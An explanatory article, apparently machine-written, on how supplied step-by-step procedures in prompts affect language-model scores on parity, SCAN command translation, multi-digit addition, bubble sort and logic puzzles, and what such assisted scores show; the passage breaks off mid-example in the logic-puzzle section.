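# Hand-written algorithms in prompts: when a model that follows a supplied procedure has solved the task

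## Finding a procedure and carrying one out

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Often, such a model fails a task when given only a description of the problem but succeeds when a person adds a step-by-step method, called a *supplied procedure*, to the input. Researchers have written supplied procedures for arithmetic, puzzles, planning problems and translating commands.

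The *unaided score* is the model's result when it gets the task statement but no method specific to the task. The *assisted score* is its result when the input, or the program that runs the model, contains such a method. When the two differ, evaluators have to decide what the assisted score shows about the model, about the person who wrote the procedure, and about the two working together. Evaluators also have to decide how to report an assisted score so that nobody mistakes it for an unaided one.

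### Prompts, exemplars, chains of thought and harnesses

A *prompt* is the text a model receives before it writes anything. It may contain instructions, a question, and *exemplars*, which are solved examples of the same kind of problem. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) calls a prompt with a few exemplars "few-shot" and a prompt without any "zero-shot", and neither kind changes the model itself.

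A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning in each exemplar, and the model imitated it on a new question. Developers have since trained models to write such reasoning without exemplars in the prompt. The model can use the text as scratch paper, reading back results it has already written. Both the content of the reasoning and its position matter. On school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning in one test, and reason after giving the answer in another. Models did about as well in both tests as they did with no reasoning.

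The *harness* is the program around the model. It builds the prompts, stores the state of the work, runs tools and determines when to call the model again. A harness can be very small. The one that Kojima and colleagues used called the model twice per question, first to get the reasoning and then, with that reasoning added to the prompt, to get an answer in the right format.

### Four parts of the work

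The parity problem is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has four 1s, so the answer is "even". Finding that answer involves four kinds of work.

*Discovery* means finding a working method without being given one. It includes finding the *decomposition*, which divides the task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into the full answer. Parity can be computed in several ways. *TEL'M* (2024), a guide to testing language models, describes the obvious one, which is to add the digits and check whether the sum is even. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes another, which reads the digits from left to right and records only the parity so far. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) describes a third, which removes identical digits in pairs until only the result remains. In the example,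 the sum is 4, the running record ends on "even", and the four 1s cancel in two pairs.

*Selection* means choosing among methods that are already known or available, and a good choice depends on who or what will carry the method out. Adding requires a total that grows with the string, while the running record takes a single bit. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* pairs the cancelling method with a model that can erase and delete what it has written, and the running record with a model that can only add to the end of its text. The model can also make the choice. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) put worked methods for addition and subtraction into one prompt, and the model had to apply the one that fitted each problem.

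*Execution* is carrying out the steps correctly, in order, to the end. It gets harder as the input gets longer, even when every step is trivial. If a model updates the running record correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its final answer for a string of *n* digits is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, because two errors cancel each other. That is 83% for 20 digits and 54% for 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

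*Stopping* means deciding that the work is finished. It can cause failure, even though it looks trivial in parity. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained small networks to translate commands into sequences of actions, then tested them on commands that needed longer sequences than any in training. The network that did best got 20.8% right, and 60.2% when the experimenters supplied the correct output length. Another network, the best across all their experiments, improved only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so most of its errors had other causes.

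The author of the prompt, the model or the harness can do any of these four parts.

### Six levels of help

The parity question can reach a model with very different amounts of the work already done. Level 1 is the bare question:

> Is the number of 1s in 1 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even?

The model must supply all four parts itself. A correct answer would still be weak evidence that it discovered a procedure, because parity is a textbook problem and the model may have learned a method for it in training. In that case, it selected and executed a method it had already learned.

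Level 2 adds a general nudge:

> Is the number of 1s in 1 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even? Let's think step by step.

The added sentence contains nothing about parity. It specifies only that there should be steps, and the model has to find them. Kojima and colleagues tested this sentence on a disguised form of parity that Wei and colleagues had introduced. A coin starts heads up, several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. Each flip represents a 1. With four people, the sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 53.8% to 87.8%. With a different phrase for extracting the answer, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is far below guessing on a yes-or-no question, so some of that larger gain was probably because answers given without the sentence were in an unusable form. The model evidently had a usable method that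 it did not apply when it answered at once. Later models also showed a gap, though a smaller one. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% on four-person coin flips with standard prompting, and both scored 100% with a chain of thought.

At level 3 the prompt contains solved examples, with answers only:

> 1 1 0: even. 0 1 0 0: odd. 1 0 1 1: odd. Is the number of 1s in 1 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even?

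The examples show the format of the answer and help clarify the question, but they contain no steps. Without the question they would not identify the task, since "odd if the string has four digits" fits all three. The model still has to find a method, carry it out and stop. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave five pretrained models a description of the parity task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off. None solved it at 128 digits, with solving defined as at least 90% accuracy after a correction for guessing. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks in their collection up to that length, and parity is not among the exceptions they list. GPT-5 needed room to write down intermediate steps, and nobody supplied a method in either condition.

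Level 4 is a hint:

> You only need to know whether the count so far is odd or even, not the count itself. Is the number of 1s in 1 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even?

This hint gives away the main idea, that one bit of memory is enough. The model must still work out the bit's starting value and how each digit changes it, then carry out the method and stop. Hints can also come from an AI agent, as in *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023), where an agent writes instructions for the coin-flip task, including the rule that an even number of flips leaves the coin heads up. The AI system then finds the procedure itself, though not in the call that answers the question. In the paper's example, the answering model tracked which side was up after each person's turn instead of counting flips, so it carried out a different method from the one in its instructions.

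At level 5 the author writes out the full rule and a worked trace, that is, a record of every step on one example:

> Keep one bit, starting at 0. Read the digits from left to right. Flip the bit at each 1 and leave it alone at each 0. Stop when no digits remain. A final bit of 0 means even, and 1 means odd. Example: 0 1 1 1. Start with 0. Read 0, bit 0. Read 1, bit 1. Read 1, bit 0. Read 1, bit 1. No digits remain. The answer is odd. Is the number of 1s in 1 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even?

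A model that follows the rule writes the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and answers "even". The prompt's author found and chose the method and wrote the test for stopping. The model only has to carry out the steps and detect when that test has been met.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues wrote a parity prompt much like this one, with two worked traces. Each step copied out the rest of the list, so the next digit was always at the front, and the trace ended when the list was empty. With this prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 95% right at 20 digits and stayed at around 80% for lists of up to 30, although the lists in the traces had no more than eight. Correct performance on inputs longer than any shown in the prompt or in training is called *length generalisation*. The model contributed some of it here, since it had to extend the pattern to lists nearly four times as long. When the prompt listed the running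 bits without explaining where they came from, accuracy fell to chance at around five digits, as it did when the examples gave only answers.

The coin-flip exemplars of Wei and colleagues also belong near this level, because they count the flips and state what an odd number does to the coin. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, with the structure of the solution in the exemplars, "all the model has to do is repeat the same steps". Small models still failed, and the ability appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Following supplied steps was an achievement in 2022, though a narrower one than solving the problem from its description.

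Level 6 keeps the rule and adds a program that feeds in one digit at a time. The fourth of its six prompts would be:

> The bit is 0. The next digit is 1. If the digit is 1, flip the bit; otherwise leave it alone. Write only the new bit.

The harness holds the string, stores each new bit, stops after the last digit and translates 0 into "even". The model is never given the whole problem. It receives only the current bit and one digit, which makes four possible inputs, and must give the right output for each. If it does so reliably, the system can handle a string of any length, but a few lines of ordinary code could do the model's part equally well.

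Real harnesses usually leave the model more to do. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of the words in a list. An exemplar showed how to split a list into sublists, each one word longer than the one before. The researchers then sent the model these sublists in turn, along with its earlier answers. Accuracy was 94.0% on four-word lists, against 84.2% with chain-of-thought exemplars, and 74.0% against 31.8% on twelve-word lists. Most of the remaining errors were letters dropped or added while joining. These are failures of execution, since the model still had to copy a growing string, which the parity program makes unnecessary.

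### What changes when the structure is in the prompt

A task has *compositional structure* when its parts and the rules for combining them determine the right answer for every combination, including ones nobody has seen before. In parity, the parts are the digits, and the rule is that two stretches of the same parity combine to "even" and two of different parity to "odd". Cutting 1 0 1 1 0 1 in the middle gives two halves with two 1s each, so both halves are even and so is the whole.

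The principle of compositionality comes from the study of language. It holds that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how grammar combines them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that the principle is empty until someone specifies the parts and the rules, because one could treat every expression as a single part with its own meaning. A table listing the parity of all 64 six-digit binary strings would trivially satisfy the principle, but it would not give the parity of a seven-digit string.

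In Lake and Baroni's example, a person who knows what "twice" means and learns the invented verb "to dax" can at once understand "dax twice". To test machines for this ability, researchers withhold some combinations during training and present them afterwards. If the learner has seen only questions and answers, and the test is well made, success on the new combinations is evidence that it found the parts and rules for itself.

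That inference fails when the parts and rules are in the prompt. Success on new combinations then shows that the model can apply rules that someone else found. A model that gets a parity question wrong without being given a rule may lack a method, or may have made a mistake in carrying out a good one. If the prompt contains a clear and correct rule, failure means that the model has trouble reading the rule or carrying it out.

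Researchers were already supplying part of the procedure to models before anyone wrote prompts. Hupkes and colleagues describe an early kind of language network that received a diagram of each sentence's grammar from the researcher. The diagram determined which words to combine and in what order, and the network learned only how to combine them, so they call it "compositional by design". Later versions had to learn the diagram too, which often took much more computation.

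## SCAN: command translation with the decomposition supplied

Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a command-translation task, to test whether a learner can find rules of combination in examples, and they tried it on small networks. Five years later, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reported that a language model could solve SCAN from a handful of exemplars, without any training. Their prompts contained the decomposition, which raises the question of how much of the solution came from the model.

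### The grammar and the splits

Every SCAN command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. The vocabulary has 13 words. Five of them ("walk", "run", "look", "jump" and "turn") name actions, and the other eight modify or connect phrases:

- "Left" and "right" put a turn before the action, so "jump left" means a left turn and a jump.
- "Opposite" puts two turns before the action.
- "Around" repeats the turn and the action four times, which takes the agent through a full circle.
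- "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them.
- "X and Y" means X, then Y. "X after Y" means Y, then X.

These rules allow 34 phrases without a repetition word. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 commands. Joining any two of those with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² = 20,808, for a total of 20,910. The longest commands have nine words, and the longest action sequences have 48 actions.

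Anyone who knows the rules can translate all 20,910 commands. To test whether a network had learned the rules, Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. With a random split that used 80% for training, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. This test was easy because the halves of most test commands had already appeared in training, paired with other halves.

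In another split, the networks trained on "jump" only by itself and on every combination of the other verbs, then had to translate commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. When "turn left" was withheld from combinations instead, the best score was 90.3%, probably because left turns occur in the action sequences of many other commands. Even then, one network that scored 90.0% did not behave as if it had a rule, since it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

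In the length split, the training set contains all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contains the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions, is a test command. Its parts all occur in training, but never in this combination. The best network scored the 20.8% reported earlier. The network that did best across all the experiments succeeded almost only on the shortest test sequences, and only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, the longest action sequences had always come from commands of that length. It failed on shorter commands such as the four-word "jump around left thrice", which needs 24 actions.

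Failure on this split can have more than one cause. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) pointed out that long sequences are notoriously hard for such networks, and therefore introduced further splits that recombine familiar words. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily demonstrate strong generalisation. By 2022, systems with symbolic components had reached 100%. According to Zhou and colleagues, some of these inferred the grammar from the training set, using elaborate training and a search through a large space of possible grammars.

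### Least-to-most prompting, step by step

Zhou and colleagues took the term *least-to-most prompting* from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts. Their version for SCAN uses two prompts. The splitting prompt has eight exemplars, each breaking a command into a list of shorter ones. The translating prompt has 14 exemplars, each with a command, its translation and an explanation. For example, the explanation for "look twice" is that repeating the output of "look" two times gives `"LOOK" * 2`. This Python notation kept the prompts within the models' input limit.

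*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The harness first adds this command to the eight splitting exemplars, and the model answers with four shorter commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". One of the exemplars splits "look around right thrice and walk", which is the same command without its last word.

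The harness then adds "look right" to the 14 translating exemplars and asks for a translation. It appends the model's answer to the prompt, sends the next command, and continues in this way until it reaches the original command. In a correct run the answers are:

| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | `"TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"` |
| look around right | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4` |
| look around right thrice | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3` |
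| walk twice | `"WALK" * 2` |
| look around right thrice and walk twice | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2` |

Each line needs only one new operation on results already in the prompt. An ordinary script then expands the last expression into a right turn and a look, repeated 12 times, followed by two walks. That makes 26 actions, so the command belongs to the test set of the length split.

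The networks of 2017 had to write out every action and stop after the right one. The language model only writes a short expression, which the script expands into actions. This expression is hardly longer for 48 actions than for 24, so much of the "length" in the length split disappears. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models could do the expansion, and found an accuracy of 99.7% when they supplied a few exemplars. The script was therefore a convenience, but it makes comparison with the older networks less exact.

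### Results on the length split

Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting with two simpler prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translating exemplars and explanations but no splitting stage. The standard prompt had only the 14 commands and their translations. All three used the Python notation and the script. The table gives the percentage of test commands that three OpenAI models translated correctly. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

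| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

On the other splits and on the full dataset, code-davinci-002 did equally well with least-to-most prompting.

The chain-of-thought condition used the same translating exemplars, so the decomposition accounts for the 83.5-point rise from 16.2% to 99.7%. The explanations contributed nothing by themselves and helped only when the model could apply them to one small step at a time. "Decomposition" here covers the eight splitting exemplars, the separate calls and the answers carried forward, and the three conditions do not show how much each of these mattered. The longer prompts probably don't explain the gain. When Zhou and colleagues used eight chain-of-thought exemplars instead of two on the last-letter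 task, the model still scored only 38.4% on twelve-word lists, far below its score with least-to-most prompting.

The best model made 13 errors on the 3,920 test commands, all in translation. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". For instance, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions, but then gave nine for "run around right thrice", which needs twelve. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order.

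Zhou and colleagues also examined 20 failures from each weaker model. In seven of code-davinci-001's failures, the model split the command wrongly. Given "run around left twice", it skipped "run around left", going directly from "run left" to the whole phrase, and lost the factor of four. It also miscopied its own earlier results. Most of text-davinci-002's failures involved "twice" and "thrice", and it sometimes output nonexistent actions such as `LOOK_LEFT`. All three models received the same procedure, so the gap between 60.7% and 99.7% reflects how well they could follow it.

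### Whether the model solved SCAN

Zhou and colleagues wrote that code-davinci-002 "can solve" SCAN with their method. Lake and Baroni had designed the dataset around the ability to extract systematic rules from training data, which they thought their networks lacked. Two of their examples are the rule that "x and y" becomes the actions for x followed by the actions for y, and the rule that "x twice" becomes the actions for x written two times.

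The translating prompt contains worked examples of both rules. Zhou and colleagues say they intended these exemplars "to fully cover the semantics of the SCAN commands", and they do, since all 13 words occur in the 14 commands and the explanations show the effect of all eight modifiers and connectives. The splitting exemplars also show the order for applying the rules. They divide a command at "and" or "after", then build up each half from the direction to "around" and finally to "twice" or "thrice". Whoever wrote the 22 exemplars had already worked out the grammar, and the experiment did not test whether the model could work it out itself.

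Zhou and colleagues write of mathematics that when people break a problem into simpler ones they can solve, "we've essentially solved the original problem". By that standard, much of the credit for solving SCAN belongs to the people who worked out how to split its commands. Lake and Baroni had suggested a similar approach as one possible remedy for their networks' failures, in which a researcher hand-codes functions for the individual modifiers and the network learns to apply and combine them. They thought it would be better if the network learned the functions too.

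The model still did a substantial part of the work. Specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples, and even with that much training, neural networks without symbolic components had failed the length split. With 14 translating exemplars, eight splitting exemplars and no training on the task, code-davinci-002 failed on only 13 commands. No command in the translating prompt has more than four words or combines "around" with "thrice", yet the model handled commands of up to nine words. It also had to split the 3,920 test commands itself by extending the pattern of eight exemplars, and none of its errors came from a wrong split. The model probably had not memorised the answers, since it would then have scored better than 16.7% with the standard prompt.

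Applying rules from a prompt also takes an ability that some networks lack. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a standard transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on SCAN with a library of SCAN's rules in its input. The library improved accuracy only slightly on the length split and lowered it on splits that withheld particular words.

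However, the comparison of 14 examples with 15,000 is weaker than it looks. The trained systems had to find the grammar's regularities in a large set of examples that nobody had chosen to explain them. The prompts needed only 14 partly because the model was efficient and partly because people who knew the grammar chose commands that would cover it. The prompts, the model and the script together solved SCAN, and the model recombined the supplied rules almost perfectly.

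### From commands to realistic questions

SCAN suited this division of labour because its commands split much like arithmetic expressions. Zhou and colleagues found much smaller gains on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. With one exemplar in each prompt, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain of thought 60.9%, although the gap was wider on problems of at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%). The model's main difficulty was finding the right subproblems, since it could nearly always solve a failed problem when the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand. A decomposition prompt written for one subject also may not work for another. An exemplar that splits word problems is little help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which needs a different kind of decomposition.

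Drozdov and colleagues extended the method to two larger language datasets. CFQ asks for English questions to be translated into SPARQL, a language for querying databases, and COGS for English sentences to be translated into logical notation. Decompositions were harder to write for both, since splitting a realistic sentence means analysing its grammar. The vocabulary was also too large for one prompt, as CFQ has more than 50 types and relations and COGS has hundreds of verbs. Phrases no longer had fixed translations, as "walk twice" does in SCAN. In CFQ, the same phrase about an art director becomes a relation between two things in one query and a description of a person in another.

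The researchers' solution was much more elaborate than two fixed prompts. A series of prompts had the model identify clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases and assemble them into a tree. A matching algorithm compared the tree with those of stored examples and chose between 4 and 35 exemplars for each CFQ question. The harness then presented a sequence of increasingly complex sentences, each complete enough to supply the context its parts needed. For CFQ, the researchers randomly sampled about 1% of the training data as stored examples. For COGS, they picked 89 examples to cover the different kinds of verbs and verb phrases. They also gave 52 database properties readable names by hand.

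With this method, code-davinci-002 averaged 95.0% on CFQ, against 90.9% for the best earlier system, which had trained on the full training set. On COGS it scored 99.2%, about level with the best trained systems. The decomposition made less difference than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, ordinary exemplars gave 80.8%, chain of thought 87.2% and the full method 94.4%. The simpler prompts were stronger baselines here because the researchers chose exemplars to suit each question and took a vote over 16 answers. Even so, a model with relevant examples could apparently recombine a good deal without a supplied decomposition.

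### Finding the rules from examples

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 1,000 SCAN commands, with five to eight solved examples in each prompt but no method. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93.1% right, DeepSeek-V3 91.9%, GPT-4o 82.9%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 24.9%. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the average from 62.8% to 60.0%. The high scores suggest that newer models needed much less help than code-davinci-002, but the scores are not directly comparable with its 16.7%, because Zheng and colleagues do not describe their commands as coming from the length split. They also warn that SCAN may have been in the models' training data.

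The same models did far worse on MiniSCAN, which replaces English with invented words. Some stand for an output word and others for a rule, such as repeating the preceding part three times, and the model has to work out which is which from 14 examples. The best score was 47.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 91.9% to 16.5%. The rules also differ from SCAN's, so the drop has more than one possible cause, but a model that already knows what "twice" means has less to discover in SCAN. On COGS, the best score with ten randomly chosen examples was 36.0%. Drozdov and colleagues had reached 99.2% on COGS with an older model, a supplied decomposition and carefully chosen exemplars.

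Zheng and colleagues also tested six models separately on stating the rules behind a set of examples and on applying the true rules when given them. The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them. On MiniSCAN, they succeeded at both for only 5.3% of the items, yet answered 16.7% correctly when they reasoned through the problem in the usual way. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B stated rules that would have led to a wrong output and then wrote the correct one. A right answer to a new combination is therefore imperfect evidence that the model has found a rule it can state.

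Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, asked models to write the rule as a program. The models saw strings of four letters, each paired with a grid of 16 cells, and the program had to generate the grids. Each position in the string had two possible letters and controlled four cells. The researchers measured how many input and output values a program had to list. Eight rules, each linking one letter to four cells, are enough, and they list 8 × 5 = 40 values. A program that lists all 16 examples separately needs 16 × 20 = 320.

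OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 47 values, close to the ideal, when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but 318 when the four cells were scattered. Its programs for the scattered layout were almost always correct on the examples, but they were essentially lookup tables, like a table of parities for all six-digit strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. The rule was equally simple in both layouts, but these models found it only when the layout made it easy to see.

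The language models in these two studies all date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. The length split is still used to test training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) includes it as one of the more challenging SCAN splits.

As another route to discovery, Lake and Baroni had suggested training a network on many small grammars until it could infer the rules of a new one. They later built such a network and presented its success as evidence of systematic generalisation. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a copy that got 95.2% of new commands right after seeing 14 examples from each grammar. But only one of the 200 test grammars contained a form of rule that had not occurred in training.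 Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word commands to 64.5% on eight-word commands, though both lengths were within the range of the training data. The network also sometimes failed on commands that required two rules in sequence, even when it could apply each rule correctly on its own.

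## Addition, sorting and logic puzzles written out as worked traces

The SCAN prompts covered the grammar but left the model to work out how to split longer commands. Two other early studies put whole algorithms into the prompt, with every intermediate state written out. Hattie Zhou and colleagues, who are not the team behind least-to-most prompting, did this for addition, subtraction, multiplication and the parity task described earlier. *GPT is becoming a Turing machine* (Jojic, Wang and Jojic, 2023) covers sorting, logic puzzles and several exercises from programming courses.

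### An addition trace that explains the carry

To add 182 and 376 by the school method, start from the right. 2 and 6 make 8. 8 and 7 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1. 1, 3 and the carried 1 make 5, and the answer is 558. Other researchers had already trained models on compact records of such calculations, called *scratchpads*. For this sum, a scratchpad would be:

```
1 8 2 + 3 7 6 , C: 0
1 8 + 3 7 , 8 C: 0
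1 + 3 , 5 8 C: 1
, 5 5 8 C: 0
5 5 8
```

Each line has the digits still to add, the answer so far and the carry, C. Every line is correct, but someone who didn't know how to add could not tell from them when to carry. The true rule, to carry 1 when the sum is more than 9, fits the trace. So does "carry 1 when one digit is even and the other is odd", because 8 and 7 are the only such pair. "Carry 1 at the second step" fits too. Further examples would eliminate some wrong rules, but the model would still need a preference for the right one, and Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on that.

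Their solution, *algorithmic prompting*, includes the calculation behind each value. For the middle step of the same sum, a trace of this kind would contain:

- Digits left to add: 1 8 in the first number and 3 7 in the second
- Last digit of each, and the carry so far: 8, 7 and 0
- Sum: 8 + 7 + 0 = 15
- Answer digit: 15 divided by 10 leaves 5, so the answer so far is 5 8
- Next carry: (15 − 5) / 10 = 1

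The last line calculates the carry by subtracting the answer digit from the sum and dividing by 10. This rule works for every pair of digits, so the model does not have to infer it. As in the parity prompt, the lists of remaining digits shrink at each step, so the model never has to find a digit in the middle of a number. Accuracy fell when Zhou and colleagues removed either feature.

Their addition prompt had three examples (128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145), with answers of up to five digits. They tested code-davinci-002 on 2,000 sums with answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which the traces began to exceed the model's limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each task at the length they chose for comparison.

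| Task | Length | Best baseline | Algorithmic prompt | Errors reduced by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 20 | 50.0 | 95.0 | 10 |
| Addition | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5 | 9 |
| Multiplication | 7 | 5.5 | 79.7 | 5 |
| Subtraction | 14 | 16.7 | 65.6 | 2 |

For parity the baseline is guessing, for multiplication it is a chain-of-thought prompt, and for the other two tasks it is solved examples without working. The extra length of the algorithmic prompts does not explain the gains. When Zhou and colleagues filled a prompt with solved examples to match the length of the algorithmic one, accuracy on a mixture of addition and subtraction did not improve.

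Multiplication left more of the work to the model. The number of steps needed to break it down into single-digit products grows with the square of the length, so Zhou and colleagues first measured how well the model could multiply a single digit by a longer number in one step. Accuracy dropped sharply when the longer number had more than three digits, so they let the model do products up to that size directly and wrote out the procedure only for the rest. They also used only problems in which at least one number was below 1,000. They fitted the size of the steps to this particular model, which is part of selecting a good method.

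### Corrupting the procedure

High accuracy doesn't prove that the model followed the trace. It could have recognised the task as addition and used a method from its training, copying only the layout from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues had reason to consider this seriously, because earlier researchers had found that shuffling the answers among ordinary solved examples did little harm to performance.

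To test whether the model was following the procedure in the prompt, the researchers put errors into it. In the equation 8+7+0=15, for example, they changed the 7 to a 6 and left everything else alone, including the 15. When a minority of the steps had such errors, accuracy fell only slightly, since the model could still pick up the correct rule from the other steps. When every step had one, accuracy fell to nearly zero. A model using its own method of addition would have continued to get the sums right.

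Whenever the model's final answer to an addition problem was right, all of its intermediate steps were right too, so it apparently reached the answer through those steps.

The test does not show whether the model followed a wrong rule from the corrupted prompt or whether the false equations just confused it. Those equations also fit more than one rule. For example, 8+6+0=15 could mean that the model should add one to each sum, which gives wrong answers, or that it should write the second digit one too low but still add the original digits, which gives right answers.

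The model took the method from the prompt, but it also relied on its training to interpret the words. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the English from the prompt but kept the keywords "Len" and "Max", for length and maximum, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the original. It fell further when they replaced the keywords with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO", and dropped significantly when they used the misleading "Str" and "Min", although the calculations stayed the same.

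### Whether the model learned the algorithm

Zhou and colleagues regard success on longer inputs as good evidence that the model "has learned the underlying algorithm". They reason that an algorithm is the same for inputs of any length, so a model that carries it out properly should do as well with 19 digits as with five, whereas one that has memorised common patterns should fail.

As with SCAN, however, the method was in the prompt, so "learned" can only mean that the model inferred from three examples how the procedure continues, and then continued it. Even this depended on how the algorithm was written out, since the same model did extremely poorly when prompted with the plain scratchpad, which records the same algorithm. The experiment did not change the model, so without a trace in the prompt, its accuracy on long sums would fall back to around 9.5%.

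The trace also makes long sums easier than they look, because each step adds only two digits and a carry. Longer numbers only add steps and lengthen the lists of remaining digits. In the error analysis, the model never got one of these small additions wrong. More than half of its wrong answers involved miscopying the remaining digits of the second number, and most errors came early in the trace, when the lists were longest. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, 90.5% accuracy on 19 digits means that the model got about 99.5% of the steps right, so its failures were slips in carrying out the procedure.

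Following a procedure is a different skill from knowing when to use it. Zhou and colleagues tried their addition prompt on word problems with large numbers, where the model first had to work out what to add. Combining the addition traces and word problems in one prompt disrupted the model's reasoning, so they used two copies of the model. One worked through the problem and sent each sum to the other, which had the addition prompt. This raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of correct additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special markers for requesting a sum interfered with the first copy's reasoning.

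### Sorting a list by hand

Bubble sort orders a list by going through it from left to right, comparing each pair of neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. It repeats this until a pass needs no swaps. Jojic and colleagues asked models how many swaps a list requires, because models could already sort short lists but could not easily guess this number.

Their prompt works through one example, the list 2 3 1 5:

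| Pass | Comparisons | List afterwards | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep 2 and 3, swap 3 and 1, keep 3 and 5 | 2 1 3 5 | 1 |
| 2 | swap 2 and 1, keep 2 and 3, keep 3 and 5 | 1 2 3 5 | 2 |
| 3 | keep all | 1 2 3 5 | 2 |

The actual prompt is much longer. For each pair, it contains the question of whether the first number is smaller, a yes or no answer, the consequence, and the whole state again: the list, the number of swaps, and a flag for whether this pass has included a swap. At the end of a pass, the flag determines whether to start another. The reason always comes before the action because a model writes from left to right and can use only the text already there.

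Each of the 100 test lists had five numbers and needed between two and five passes, so the model had to apply the stopping rule rather than copy the example's three passes. Code-davinci-002 got 74% right. The best ordinary prompt scored 27%, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored 23%.

A second prompt, with the same algorithm and the same example list, scored 100%. The main difference was that its state also included the current position in the list. Both prompts described bubble sort correctly, and the 26-point gap came from how they kept track of the state.

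Jojic and colleagues also wrote prompts without any complete example. These prompts gave the first few steps for one list, then unconnected fragments from others, covering the six kinds of step that bubble sort can require. As the model worked, the harness deleted everything except the prompt and the latest state. These prompts averaged between 97% and 99%. The model had to assemble the procedure, though the prompt supplied every part of it.

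The deletions also prevented errors caused by the model's own output. In another experiment, Jojic and colleagues had the model complete the statement "Because 2<1 is" after a series of true statements such as "Because 2<7 is true". With only a few of these before it, "false" was much more likely than "true". After more than seven, "true" was usually more likely. A long, correct trace can therefore cause an error, because the model continues the pattern instead of making the comparison.

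### Logic puzzles and a faulty loop

The logical-deduction puzzles come from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each puzzle gives clues about the order of five objects, such as that one book is to the left of another, and asks a question about the order. The best GPT-3 result in BIG-bench was 32%, and guessing gives 20%. With a prompt by Jojic and colleagues, code-davinci-002 solved 76%. The comparison is not controlled, since the 32% came from other researchers' tests of the GPT-3 family.

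The prompt contains one small puzzle with three objects. The first object is the biggest, the second is smaller than the third, and the first is bigger than the second. The worked solution calls their sizes x, y and z, and the biggest object should get a 3. It starts with an arbitrary assignment, x = 2, y = 3, z = 1, and checks the clues in turn:

1. x should be 3 but is 2. The 3 belongs to y, so swap x and y. Now x = 3, y = 2, z = 1.
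2. y should be less than z but is not, so swap them. Now x = 3, y = 1, z = 2.
3. x should be greater than y, and it is.

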